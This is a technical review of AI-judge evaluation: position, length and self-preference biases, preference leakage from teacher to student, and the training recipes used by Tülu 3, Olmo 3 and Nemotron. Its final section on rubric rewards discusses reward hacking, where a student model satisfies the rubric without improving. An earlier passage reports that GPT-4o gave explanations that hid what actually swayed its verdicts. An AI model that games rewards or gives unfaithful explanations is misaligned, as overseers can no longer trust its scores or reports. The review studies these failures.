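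Differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in MT-Bench scores among ten current frontier models. The figure for Arena-Hard was 15.7%, but it is based on just 17 questions. MT-Bench scores can still distinguish a poor chat model from a good one, but they're no longer much use for ranking the best models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) covers 60 benchmarks and reports that the top models' scores are closer together on older ones. Open-ended questions did not clearly prevent this, but larger test sets were associated with more widely spread scores. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), an AI judge graded summaries on three public datasets from 1 to 10, and every model averaged at least 9.97 for hallucination.

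### Comparing answers instead of grading them

Judges disagree far less when they choose between two answers than when they grade each answer separately. Anand had four judges compare the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o-mini, and the judges' disagreement about which systems were better was tiny compared with the real differences between the systems. This favours the format of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard over MT-Bench's grades.

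When an AI judge compares two answers, their order again affects the result. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons, so a paper that always put its own model first could report a typical improvement even if the model were no better. In Anand's review of published papers, only 15.9% of those with an AI-judged comparison reported controlling for order.

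Balancing the order in which the judge sees the answers removes order bias, but the results are still noisy. Anand estimates that with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and one judge, the smallest detectable difference is 9.8 points. About 70% of the published gains fell below the thresholds for benchmarks of this size. He measured these thresholds with his own questions, judges and baseline, so they are only a rough guide to other people's results.

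### How current judges differ

Judges now vary so much that GPT-4's old error rates can't be assumed to apply to other models. Norman's team measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when asked the same question again, so repeating a test won't expose this bias.

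By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a bias of 12.5 points in Norman's study. The results probably conflict because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie. Zheng's team had already found that judges always call identical answers a tie, even if they favour the first of two answers of merely similar quality.

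Soumik's tests of length and formatting are more informative. For length, he used 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. For formatting, the content was the same, but one answer used headings, lists and bold text. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one:

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
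|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The direction of the length bias varies by model family. The Llama and Gemini judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's preference was a net difference of only six pairs and could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was a cut-off version of it, so none simply ignored content.

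Norman's team reports almost no length bias in any of its 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team correlated verdicts with the difference in length between real MT-Bench answers, but length and quality often vary together in real answers, so Soumik's controlled pairs are better suited to isolating the effect of length. Anand also found a correlation of 0.21 to 0.25 between length and score on the public benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt Norman's near-zero figures.

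People may also prefer formatted answers, so a judge's preference for them is not necessarily an error. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it at nearly the same rate, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish how large the gap is.

Irrelevant information can also sway a judge. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) listed 12 kinds of bias and tested for them by altering an answer or the judge's instructions, for example by adding a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. Any change in the verdict is then due to the alteration.

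Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used the same approach with made-up dates. GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. In its explanations, GPT-4o cited clarity and completeness but never mentioned the dates.

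This weakens one advantage that Zheng's team claimed for AI judges, that they explain their verdicts. When a human rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. But a reasonable explanation can persuade people even if it doesn't describe how the judge reached its verdict.

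### What the remedies achieve

The most common remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench's human votes from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive, the same method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. MT-Bench's human votes include many ties, so recording more of them can raise agreement without the judge getting better at identifying the better answer.

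On MT-Bench, the best method was to judge the answers in both orders, using a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5%. No method made a significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar, reasoning alone was the safer choice, and it raised Claude from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also reduced some judges' preference for formatting, but Soumik found nothing that reliably reduced length bias across models.

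Because the best remedy depends on the judge and the task, Norman's team recommends testing each judge before use. Its checklist includes reporting κ as well as raw agreement, swapping the order of answers, repeating the test at least three times, and using both a benchmark based on human preferences and one with objectively correct answers.

Adding AI judges makes a ranking more stable but only somewhat more accurate. Anand tested this on summaries that three experts had also scored. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. The AI judges' three top-ranked systems matched the experts' top three only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing, and adding judges or articles did not improve this.

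## Bias when the judge is related to the teacher

If GPT-4 helps to train a student model and then grades it, as it did with Zephyr, a high score may mean that the student's answers are good or only that they resemble GPT-4's own, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

When GPT-4 is both teacher and judge, the bias depends on how the student was trained. A student that imitates GPT-4's answers picks up its wording and layout, which GPT-4 may rate highly regardless of content. A student trained on GPT-4's rankings learns to write whatever GPT-4 ranks highly, so its score should rise even where GPT-4's preferences are mistaken. New test questions don't remove the bias, because the judge applies the same preferences to them.

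### Judges' preference for their own answers

The simplest form of this bias is a judge favouring its own answers, which Zheng and colleagues looked for in the MT-Bench data. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether self-preference was the cause. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which they considered hard.

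Later studies avoided this problem by having many judges grade the same answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that can process images, eleven models graded their own and one another's conversations. Suppose a model averages 60 points across all judges, and as a judge it gives scores five points lower than average. Without self-preference, it would give itself about 55, so if it gives itself 58, the extra three points are self-preference. All eleven models favoured themselves by this measure, with an average self-preference of 2.6 points. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was far larger, at 32 points.

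Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias.

Other studies find that some judges don't favor their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, that weaker Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Several gave their own work higher scores, but this apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and how strictly each judge scored.

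### Is the preference deserved?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check which answer is correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, its answer was the correct one 97% of the time.

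But when Qwen's answer was wrong, it chose that answer 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when they did make one.

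Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) objected in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may miss its own mistakes because it can't solve the problem, and so might accept a wrong answer from any model, rather than because it favours itself. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and compared how likely the judge was to choose each.

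Roytburg and colleagues controlled for apparent self-preference by comparing how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answers with how likely it was to choose other models' wrong answers. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models'. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself, choosing its own with a probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points higher. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. Having the judge reason before its verdict had reduced the bias in Chen, Wei and colleagues' study, but it helped inconsistently when the control was applied.

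The control may hide a preference for familiar text, which could inflate a student model's score. Another model's wrong answer may read much like the judge's own. If the judge prefers familiar text, it will overrate both answers, and the subtraction will cancel out the effect.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers, by comparing each judge with a panel of three unrelated models. The panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 questions. Qwen2.5-72B if anything underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the panel would have suggested self-preference by Qwen. Small models showed much more bias than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B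 gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version.

### Recognition or familiarity

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that judges picked out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the judges to be better or worse at this, their self-preference rose or fell in proportion.

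*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a different explanation. Judges gave unduly high ratings to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. A model can usually predict its own answers easily, so it would favour them even without recognising them as its own. This explanation matters more for student models, because it implies that a judge could also favour text by other models that write as it does.

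Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found such a preference within model families. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four, and no judge saw its own answers. A simple count made the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge almost fair, but mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same family:

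| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased. The average advantage was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in an AlpacaEval top ten. Controlling for quality with human verdicts, on the pairs that had them, did not shrink the effect.

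Judges also gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. Awuni and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove causation.

### The preference leakage experiment

A student trained on a teacher's answers is less closely related to the teacher than another model from the same family is. It may come from a different company and share only the training text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour such students. They define preference leakage as inflated scores from a judge related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

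GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, which produced six students. They avoided the developers' chat versions because these might already have learned from another AI teacher. They compared students that shared a base model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, using the teachers as judges.

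Two judges that see the same answers should give similar win rates. The leakage score measures how far each judge departs from their average in favour of its own student:

leakage score = ½ × [ (W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B ]

W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and M_A is that student's average win rate across both judges. W_BB and M_B are the same quantities for judge B and its student. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%. Both students then average 50%, each term is (60 − 50) / 50, and the score is 20%. When win rates are near 50%, the score roughly equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

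In one of the real comparisons, on AlpacaEval, each judge rated its own student the winner. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%. The score for this comparison is 18.4%.

The table shows average scores over the two benchmarks. The rows with Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from an additional experiment:

| The two teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
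|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was large in four of the six pairings and close to zero in the other two, both of which included Llama. It is impossible to tell from the score which judge is responsible. If judge A is neutral and judge B gives its own student a 70% win rate, the score is about 21%, nearly the same as when both judges are biased. To identify the biased judges, Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the annotators' verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

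A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. If GPT-4o and Llama favor the same kinds of answers, they would agree about the two students even when both rate them higher than people would.

A large score doesn't prove that the judge responds to something irrelevant, because the two judges may have different standards. They see the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain their disagreement. A model that rates thorough answers highest will write thorough answers, teach its student to write them, and then rate the student highly for them. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether users also want thorough answers.

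The exact percentages also depend on the set-up. Three repeated runs gave nearly identical results, but rewording the judges' prompt raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The effect also appeared in Chinese, with an average score of 32.1% for students based on Qwen 3 8B.

### How closely related the models must be

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

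| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, and GPT-4o was the judge. Adding this intermediate model hardly reduced the bias. A developer could choose an open teacher model and a judge from another company and still get inflated scores if the teacher had been trained on the judge's answers. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so this can be impossible to check.

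In the same-series comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series comparison, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakness of these older judges may explain part of the drop to 2.8%, since a judge that picked winners at random would have a leakage score of about zero.

The researchers also replaced some of the teacher's data with answers from humans or other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

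The score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 5.2% after DPO on its rankings, and −2.7% when the student had no training and only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. The DPO students first learned from human-written examples and then from the teachers' rankings of response pairs, so they never imitated the teacher's text. This probably explains much of the difference between the two training methods.

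DPO may also have changed the students less than fine-tuning on 30,000 answers did. The 5.2% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to the many students that both imitate a teacher and train on its rankings.

### What the judges respond to

The judges in this experiment could not recognise their own students' answers. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from a student trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognition has been proposed as the explanation for self-preference, but it doesn't seem to explain preference leakage.

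The students' answers still contained detectable traces of their teachers. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell which of three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

To see which marks mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time, while keeping the meaning:

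| Feature removed | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the leakage roughly in half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. The rewriting model also has its own style, which would make all the answers more alike, so the test can't cleanly separate the effects of the three features.

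Familiarity would explain these results, since a teacher should find it easy to predict the text of a student that imitates it. Li and colleagues did not measure this, but Chen, Wang and colleagues have related evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same UltraChat conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. The models overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own chat versions. Learning from the same teacher probably made the two models' answers more alike, which weakened each model's preference for its own.

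Leakage was lowest for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher for writing and programming, where many answers are acceptable. One statement in the paper, that leakage is greater for objective questions, contradicts the reported results and is probably a slip.

### Evidence from real leaderboards

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have all used GPT-4 models as judges and ranked students of GPT models. This shows that the conditions for preference leakage are common, but it doesn't show how much leakage changes the rankings.

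To estimate this bias, Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, with their ranks in Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

This evidence is weak, because a total gain of four places across three models, on a list of about 40, could easily be chance. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and the Vicuna models might have gained for other reasons, such as the length of their answers. The evidence would be convincing only if comparable models with unrelated teachers did not move up, or if the Vicuna models dropped when an unrelated judge graded the same answers.

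### A test with newer models

In the closest thing to an independent replication, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent leakage. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data, and the judges included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

If Claude favoured students of its own family, the scores it gave them should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 3,800. For correctness, the gap by which Claude's scores exceeded GPT's grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for one student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the other. Across seven measures and two students, three changes were clearly in the predicted direction and six clearly in the opposite direction, and no measure showed the predicted change in both students.

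The test could easily have missed a real effect. Claude wrote all the data at every dataset size, so the students may already have learned its style from the first 1,000 examples. The test also had no comparison student trained on another teacher's data, and no human expert graded the answers. DeShong and colleagues call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect control because its scores differed from the other judges' scores in several ways.

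The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured indirectly supports Li and colleagues' results. It averaged 6.7 points, similar to the 8.9% leakage score for judges from the teacher's series, but the answers came from models in the judge's family, not from students trained on those models' output. A direct replication would repeat the crossed design on current models, with at least two teachers judging each other's students and human verdicts for every pair.

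### Correcting the judge's scores

Li and colleagues also tested five ways to reduce the bias. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, and measured its *error bias*. Taking people's verdicts as correct, this is the share of the favoured side's losses that GPT-4 reversed, minus the share of its wins that GPT-4 reversed. If GPT-4 reversed 30 of 100 losses and 12 of 100 wins, the error bias would be 18 points. Zero would mean that GPT-4's mistakes favoured neither side.

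| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reason step by step first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtract an estimate based on similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, *contextual calibration*, made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on a held-out set of similar comparisons and adjusts the new verdicts. Telling the judge to be fair did not help, which makes sense if the judge can't identify which answers come from related models. Paraphrasing did not help either, although rewriting had reduced the leakage scores.

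The paper describes these pairs inconsistently. In one place, the pairs include an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and in another, they compare GPT-4's own answer with a student's. If the second description is right, the test measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its students' answers, and the improvement might not carry over to preference leakage.

### Unrelated judges and human checks

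A simpler precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of distillation into very small models, used three judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, none from the same family as the teacher or student. The judges graded each answer only against the source article, because grading against the teacher's answer would have rewarded mimicry. The researchers trusted a finding only if it held under each judge separately.

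Developers can also use one judge for training and another for evaluation, as in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026). The paper acknowledges that the models' original training data may still overlap. A small judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts isn't independent of GPT-4 either. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that such a judge may inherit GPT-4's preference for its own answers.

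Another check is to repeat the evaluation with several judges. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11 AI tutors almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. But correlations can be this high even when one judge ranks its related student higher than the other judges do. If one of 11 models moves up two places and the two it passes each drop by one, the correlation is still 0.97. A developer should therefore compare the related student's rank across judges.

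Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones is the most direct check for this bias, and a few hundred comparisons can be enough if the bias is large. Suppose a related judge gives a student a 62% win rate against a fixed baseline, while people who compare 400 of the same pairs give it 53%. The human figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance. At about $1 per label, the check would cost $400. Detecting a two-point gap with similar confidence would take about 2,400 pairs, and several annotators per pair if people often disagree.

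## How published training recipes divide work between AI and human annotators

Developers have to choose AI teachers and judges long before researchers finish measuring these models' biases, and some publish their choices in technical reports. These reports are only observational evidence, because a developer usually changes many things at once and keeps what raises its test scores. A report therefore shows that a method was useful to the developer, but not that the AI labels match what people value.

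### Who does what

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its data and code along with its models. *Tulu 3* (2024) extends the UltraFeedback method, and *Olmo 3* (2025) partly abandons it. NVIDIA describes its Nemotron models in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It also pays people to compare answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released one dataset of these comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

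| Recipe or dataset | Prompts | Answers | Preferences or selection | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | Chatbot users, volunteers, paid workers and GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, other models and some people | GPT-4o | Benchmarks, some kept unseen during development |
| *Olmo 3* | Existing datasets, with new prompts from models | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT models | A fixed rule and GPT-4.1 | Benchmarks, and staff reading the answers |
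| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Chatbot users, coding contests, GitHub issues and models | GLM-5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek models, GPT-OSS-120B and others | NVIDIA's reward model for chat, programs for code | Benchmarks, some with translations that people had verified |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Chatbot users | 17 models | Three to five people per pair | Two tests of reward models |

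SmolLM 3, a small Hugging Face model, went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning, according to *Olmo 3*.

People still write many of the prompts, but at least 30% of those in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data came from GPT-4o. To avoid repetitive prompts, the developers gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, from a collection of about 250,000. Leaving out this data cut the 8B model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. This drop overstates the data's general benefit, because the developers had built the instruction-following prompts around the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests.

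### What replaced GPT-4

GPT-4o wrote many of Tülu 3's example answers and supplied its preference ratings, a year after Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of Olmo 3's reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download them. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3.2 write mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B write code, and GLM-5 write several answers to each chat prompt, from which a reward model picked the best. Four months later, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept its mathematics and science problems but had Kimi K3 write new solutions to all of them.

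The choice of judge seems to matter less than the choice of teacher. The Tülu 3 team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, then trained a model on each set of labels. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The score with Llama 3.1 405B was within 0.1 points of the score with GPT-4o, and the team chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient.

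The same experiment gives a rough check on preference leakage. AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, but the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings scored 20.6, slightly below the 21.5 scored by the model trained on rankings from Llama 3.1 405B. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that rankings cause much less leakage than imitation. The evidence is weak, though, because 10,000 prompts may have changed the models too little for leakage to appear.

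### Preference pairs without a judge

For Olmo 3, the developers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the models that wrote the answers. The resulting model was no better than one trained on the older data, and sometimes worse. The developers suspected that nearly all the new answers were good, which left too little difference between the chosen and rejected ones.

The Olmo 3 developers made the rejected answers worse. In *delta learning*, Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one. No judge compares the two, because the developers assume that the larger model's answer is better. All the preference pairs for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering came from this method. For the ordinary chat version, the developers added pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The answers it judged always included some from weak models,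 and the worst answer was always the rejected one.

The averages over a set of benchmarks, most of them with fixed answers, show how much the contrast mattered for a 7B reasoning model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the chosen and rejected answers | 72.9 |

Training the model to copy the chosen answers made it worse on every test, even though Qwen3 32B, which wrote all of those answers, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Zephyr's ablation had found the same pattern with a mixture of teachers. The result with Qwen3 32B limits Sharma and colleagues' argument that imitating a strong teacher can replace preference training. *Olmo 3* suggests that the model had already learned from better examples and so had nothing to gain from imitating Qwen3 32B.

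The rule still introduces a length bias, because larger models tend to write longer answers. In chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

### On-policy distillation

Several recent recipes use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token the student generates. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with new forms of distillation.

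The method minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text that the student wrote. At one position it is:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(k) × log [S(k) / T(k)]

S(k) and T(k) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token k, and the sum covers every possible token. The full objective adds up this quantity over all positions in an answer, then averages the totals over the student's answers.

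Suppose the student has written "8 + 4 =" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| twelve | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

The score of token k is log T(k) − log S(k). The reverse KL here is 0.2 × (−1.10) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.59. The training program doesn't have to calculate this sum, because the score of the one token the student writes equals, on average, the negative of the reverse KL.

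Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers instead minimises the *forward* KL, which averages over text from the teacher. Minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL give different results when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher begins half its answers one way and half another. A student that always uses the first opening has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward KL, because it gives the second opening zero probability. A student trained by on-policy distillation can therefore keep some of its teacher's habits and lose others, which could exaggerate a slant.

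Feedback on the student's own mistakes matters most in long answers, where one wrong token can lead to more. In an older analysis of imitation learning, a learner with error rate ε can accumulate a loss proportional to εL² over L steps if it trains only on the teacher's path, compared with εL if the teacher corrects it along the path it takes itself. Lambert treats these bounds as an analogy, since they don't strictly apply to language models.

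NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, in fields such as software engineering, web search and office work. Each prompt went to the teacher for its field. One answer per prompt was enough, compared with 16 in the preceding reinforcement learning, probably because the student got a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer. NVIDIA then trained new teachers from the improved student and repeated the process.

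A developer with no stronger teacher can use the same model as both teacher and student. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had a judge look for common bugs in its Composer 2.5 model's work and insert a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model to bring its answers without the hint closer to those it gave with the hint.

Scoring individual tokens usually requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens in the same way, so the method works best within one model family. Several of Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers started from versions of the student. Developers who use a teacher from the student's own family lose the partial protection against subliminal learning that a teacher from another family provides.

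### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubric rewards* extend reinforcement learning from tasks a program can check, such as arithmetic and code, to tasks it can't, such as writing a clear explanation. A model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge decides which of them an answer meets. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has strict rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as using engaging language.

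Other rubrics give each criterion a weight. Suppose the prompt is to explain why ice floats, and two answers get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that molecules in ice form an open structure | 3 | No | Yes |
| Gives an everyday example | 1 | Yes | No |
| Claims that ice floats because it is cold | −2 | Yes | No |

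A simple reward adds the weights of the criteria marked "yes" and divides by the highest possible total, 9. Answer A gets (5 + 1 − 2) / 9, or 0.44, and answer B gets 8/9, or 0.89. If training then subtracts the average reward for the prompt, as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning does, A gets −0.22 and B gets +0.22, so the student becomes more likely to write answers like B.

Narrow questions should make the judge more reliable, since AI and human labellers agreed more when they had definite criteria. But a student model can also learn just to satisfy the rubric. In this case, any everyday example adds 0.11 to the reward, however unhelpful it is, and a false statement that the rubric doesn't mention doesn't lower the reward. If the same model writes and applies the rubrics, it may overlook the same faults both times.

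Lambert writes that rubric rewards have meaningfully improved performance in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality, but he gives no figures. The results for Olmo 3 help show how a student model responds to a judge's reward, though its judge, Qwen3 32B, didn't use a rubric. The judge scored each chat answer from 0 to 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer.

The model earned higher rewards from this judge when the developers trained it on chat prompts alone than when they mixed in mathematics and instruction-following. Training on instruction-following alone, where a program checked the answers, also produced higher rewards than mixed training, but it brought no clear advantage on IFEval, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell. *Olmo 3* suggests that mixing subjects reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

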